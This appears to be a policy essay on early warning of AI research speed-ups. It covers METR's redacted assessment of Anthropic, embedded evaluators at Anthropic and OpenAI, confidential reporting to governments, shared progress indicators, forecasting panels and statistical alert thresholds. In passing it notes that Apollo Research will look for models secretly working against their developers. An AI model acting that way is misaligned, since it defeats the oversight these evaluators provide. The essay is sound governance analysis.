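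In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company withheld details because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because a rival with enough chips could quickly use a better training method. But a company has both reasons at once, and outsiders can't tell which one explains a particular redaction. Anthropic was also preparing to go public that same month.

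METR said the redactions force the public to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. This matters more than it would for a simple measurement, because much of the redacted evidence, which no other team has seen, could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, while METR was still working, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access".

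On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The company cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. It also names two more evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. McCandlish has described this programme as separate from the acceleration study, which began earlier.

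OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, a set of pledges AI companies signed in September.

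None of these four projects is a study of how fast OpenAI's models are improving. METR might still notice an unusually capable model, since it can sample saved versions from the largest run. But so far, OpenAI's programme is much less useful for early warning of a break in the trend than the 11 weeks METR spent on Anthropic's data.

The access is also narrower than an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months under "scoped rules of access", and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney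 Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, notes that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

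The publication terms are better in one respect. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of them. OpenAI may ask for the redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers would then at least know that a gap exists and roughly where.

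Some critics think the teams are too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right about a full audit, but tracking a few measures of progress is a much smaller job, and six people could do it if the company gave them the numbers promptly.

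Dependence on the companies is harder to fix. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it access to their models and free use of them, and it cannot do without their cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this dependence unusually frankly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their best internal models and shared information about the pace of progress. They had no right to approve the final report, but any of them could have left the project without the public knowing. METR contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. It stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards next time.

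An evaluator can also become too close to a company through money or jobs. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help. A legal right of access would help more, because an evaluator could then publish an unwelcome finding without risking its next project.

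### Confidential reports to governments

Redaction matters less if someone outside the company can read the full text. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted version. Routine reporting would be faster. Every quarter, each large developer could send a national testing institute its latest internal scores and its estimate of how much AI is speeding up its research. It would also report any sharp change within days. The institute would compare the companies and tell ministers whether the pace had changed. The summaries California already requires about internally used models could be a starting point.

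Aviation has a precedent for sharing early warnings. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, removed the names and circulated the lessons. NASA does not regulate airlines, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The system has succeeded in getting people to report, with about two million reports received, but its effect on accidents is hard to separate from that of other safety measures.

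AI companies have more to lose by reporting than pilots, whose near misses seldom involve trade secrets. A leaked report on a new training method could be worth billions to a rival. The institute could reduce this risk by asking for scores and rates of progress but not the methods behind them. It would also need the right to check some of the figures, because companies may understate an acceleration to avoid restrictions.

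Keeping a warning secret from rivals doesn't prevent a race between governments. Officials might press the advantage if they learn that their own companies have suddenly pulled ahead, or spend more to catch up if they learn that they are behind. Giving several governments the same warning at the same time would remove some of the fear that one of them is hiding a lead, but it would also increase the number of people who could leak the warning. No arrangement of this kind has yet had a real test with AI companies.

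### Agreed indicators

Reports from different companies are useful only if the companies measure the same things. Companies and evaluators would have to choose a few indicators, define them the same way and measure them on unreleased models. The chip industry did something similar. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that Gordon Moore tracked several quantities in the 1960s, including the cost per transistor and the number of pins on a chip, and found after some years that the number of transistors followed a neat curve. The curve predicted progress so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association later adopted it in a formal roadmap shared by competing firms.

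One candidate for AI is perplexity, which OpenAI has released for its models over time, according to Mowshowitz. It is a way of expressing loss:

perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely tokens. Chinchilla's estimated loss of 1.97 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.2. Because loss falls smoothly as compute grows, a sudden drop below the expected curve would be a fairly clear sign of a better pre-training method, and rivals could not copy the method from the number alone. To compare results, companies would need to measure loss on the same hidden text and convert it to loss per character, because they divide text into tokens differently.

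Perplexity would not reveal a trend break caused by reinforcement learning, which changes what models can do without necessarily improving their predictions of ordinary text. A second indicator would have to cover skill on long tasks, though Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A third could track research progress, for example through the compute needed to reach a fixed score. METR had asked Anthropic in May to report more measures of this kind because they can change before a finished model's performance does.

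Once companies know the indicators, they may train their models to score well on them, so evaluators would have to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly. Companies could also treat a published progress curve as a target, as chip manufacturers did with the pace set by the chip roadmap. A public ranking of internal AI progress might have the same effect.

Evaluators can publish combined figures instead. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposed that METR regularly assess each company and merge the results into a public report on the whole industry, and the four-company project was the first attempt. But if METR published the average speed-up at four companies, each could work out the average of the other three by subtracting its own figure. A broad range, such as "between 1.5x and 2x at the fastest company", would reveal less and still be enough for a government to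 act on.

### Standing panels and rehearsals

A standing panel of forecasters could judge within days what a change in the indicators means, because its members would already know the questions and each other's track records. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is the main trial of this approach so far, and most of its forecasts have underestimated technical progress. Its members work from public information, so a small panel with confidential access to the indicators might do better, though it would need the same protection against leaks as the testing institutes.

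The Delphi technique is one way to run such a panel. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, organisers summarise the answers and return them for comment, and the experts then give ratings without having to defend a position in front of the group. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used it in 2020 to decide what research on AI forecasting should cover. Of the 32 experts they invited, 15 took part and 12 completed the ratings. Checking forecasts against events and making forecasts useful for decisions were among the highest priorities. A panel could make its forecasts more useful for decisions by answering conditional questions in advance, as METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried in the pilot they describe in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. A minister who receives an alert would then already know how the experts would interpret it.

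In a scenario exercise, officials, companies and evaluators rehearse their response to a warning to see where it fails. They might find that an institute has no lawful way to share a company's figures with the ministry that needs them.

From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise with federal agencies and twelve states that simulated an influenza pandemic beginning in China. The draft report that October described confusion over who was in charge and shortages of medical supplies. COVID-19 reached the United States about three months later, before officials had fixed either problem. The exercise had identified the right weaknesses, but nobody was required to fix them by a set date. A similar exercise for AI would need a named official and a short deadline for each problem it found.

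### Deciding the response in advance

A commitment to act is harder to argue away if it is made before the warning, but the action will still come late if it depends on a slow indicator. Under a 1991 American law, if a bank's equity (the owners' money that absorbs losses) falls to 2% of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to close the bank or take control of it. Congress wanted to stop officials from giving failing banks more time, as they had in the 1980s. The rule limited delay, but in 2011 the US Government Accountability Office found that it had not prevented heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund, partly because a bank's capital tends to fall only after the bank is already in serious trouble.

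Anthropic's own early warning threshold had a different weakness, in that nobody could say for certain whether the company had crossed it. METR said only that this was plausible for the mid-July models, while Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already passed the level its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description of the speed-up than "less than two". The two organisations were still discussing this difference almost four months after the models first existed, though it was far smaller than the measurement error.

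A more workable rule would specify each step in advance. The example below assumes an index on which the company's best model normally gains 15 points a year.

| Part of the rule | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Points that the company's best model, released or not, has gained in six months |
| Threshold | 1.5 times the normal gain of 7.5 points, or 11.25 |
| First step | The company tells the national testing institute in confidence within a week |
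| Verification | Embedded evaluators retest the model on hidden tasks within a month |
| If the retest agrees | The evaluators publish the size of the speed-up, and the company gives the model no more freedom in its research until safeguards named in advance are in place |
| If it disagrees | The institute closes the alert and records it as false |

The company should have to count the deadline for an alert from the date training ends, or it could postpone the alert by testing the model late. Evaluators can check that date against the training records.

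If the measured six-month gain has a standard error of 4 points, the error will sometimes make a company's normal pace look like a speedup or hide a doubling of its pace.

| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm at the normal pace | Chance of missing a doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 32% | 8% |
| 1.5x | 17% | 17% |
| 1.75x | 8% | 32% |
| 2x | 3% | 50% |

A 2x threshold misses a real doubling in pace half the time, because the measured value is as likely to fall below 2 as above it. A lower threshold detects more doublings but produces more false alarms. With five companies all at their normal pace, a 1.5x threshold would produce at least one false alarm in 62% of six-month periods.

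Waiting for more data makes both false alarms and misses less likely. Over twelve months, with the same standard error, a 1.5x threshold has a 3% chance of each. But the warning then comes six months later, and at double speed, models advance in that time by as much as they used to in a year.

How certain a government needs to be depends on what it would do next. If a needless response costs F and a missing response costs L, acting is worthwhile when the probability p of a real acceleration satisfies

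p > F / (F + L)

A closer look takes little effort. If failing to take one when it is needed does ten times as much harm as taking one needlessly, it is worthwhile when the probability that it is needed is above 9%. For a step that restricts the company's research, the two mistakes might be equally harmful, so the probability should be above 50%.

The rule's two stages roughly match these levels. Suppose a real doubling is under way in one half-year out of ten. After a first alarm at 1.5x, the chance that a doubling is under way is about 35%, which is high enough to justify the confidential notice and the retest but too low for restrictions. If the retest also exceeds 1.5x and the two tests' errors are independent, the chance rises to 71%. In practice the tests would share some errors, because both would favour tasks that a computer can mark, so the real figure would be lower. Repeated false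 alarms would make officials less willing to respond, so the institute should publish how many it has had.

Announcing a confirmed alert publicly could still speed up a race, because rivals would learn that a large acceleration is possible, even if the evaluators describe no methods, and some would look harder for it. Keeping the first alert confidential until it is confirmed at least prevents a false alarm from having that effect. Keeping a confirmed alert secret would leave the public and most governments unprepared, and rivals might hear about the advance anyway from staff who change jobs.

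The rule would have given its first alert at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. The company's normal gain on its own index was 6.8 points in six months, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend. If the previous best model was on the trend line six months earlier, the gain was 12.6 points, or about 1.9 times normal. The alert would have brought evaluators in about seven months before METR published, in time to follow Anthropic's three later unreleased models as they finished training. If Mythos Preview had turned out to be a single jump, the alert would have meant a month of testing and some extra paperwork. The threshold is easier to choose with hindsight, and a company with noisier scores might have had several false alarms.
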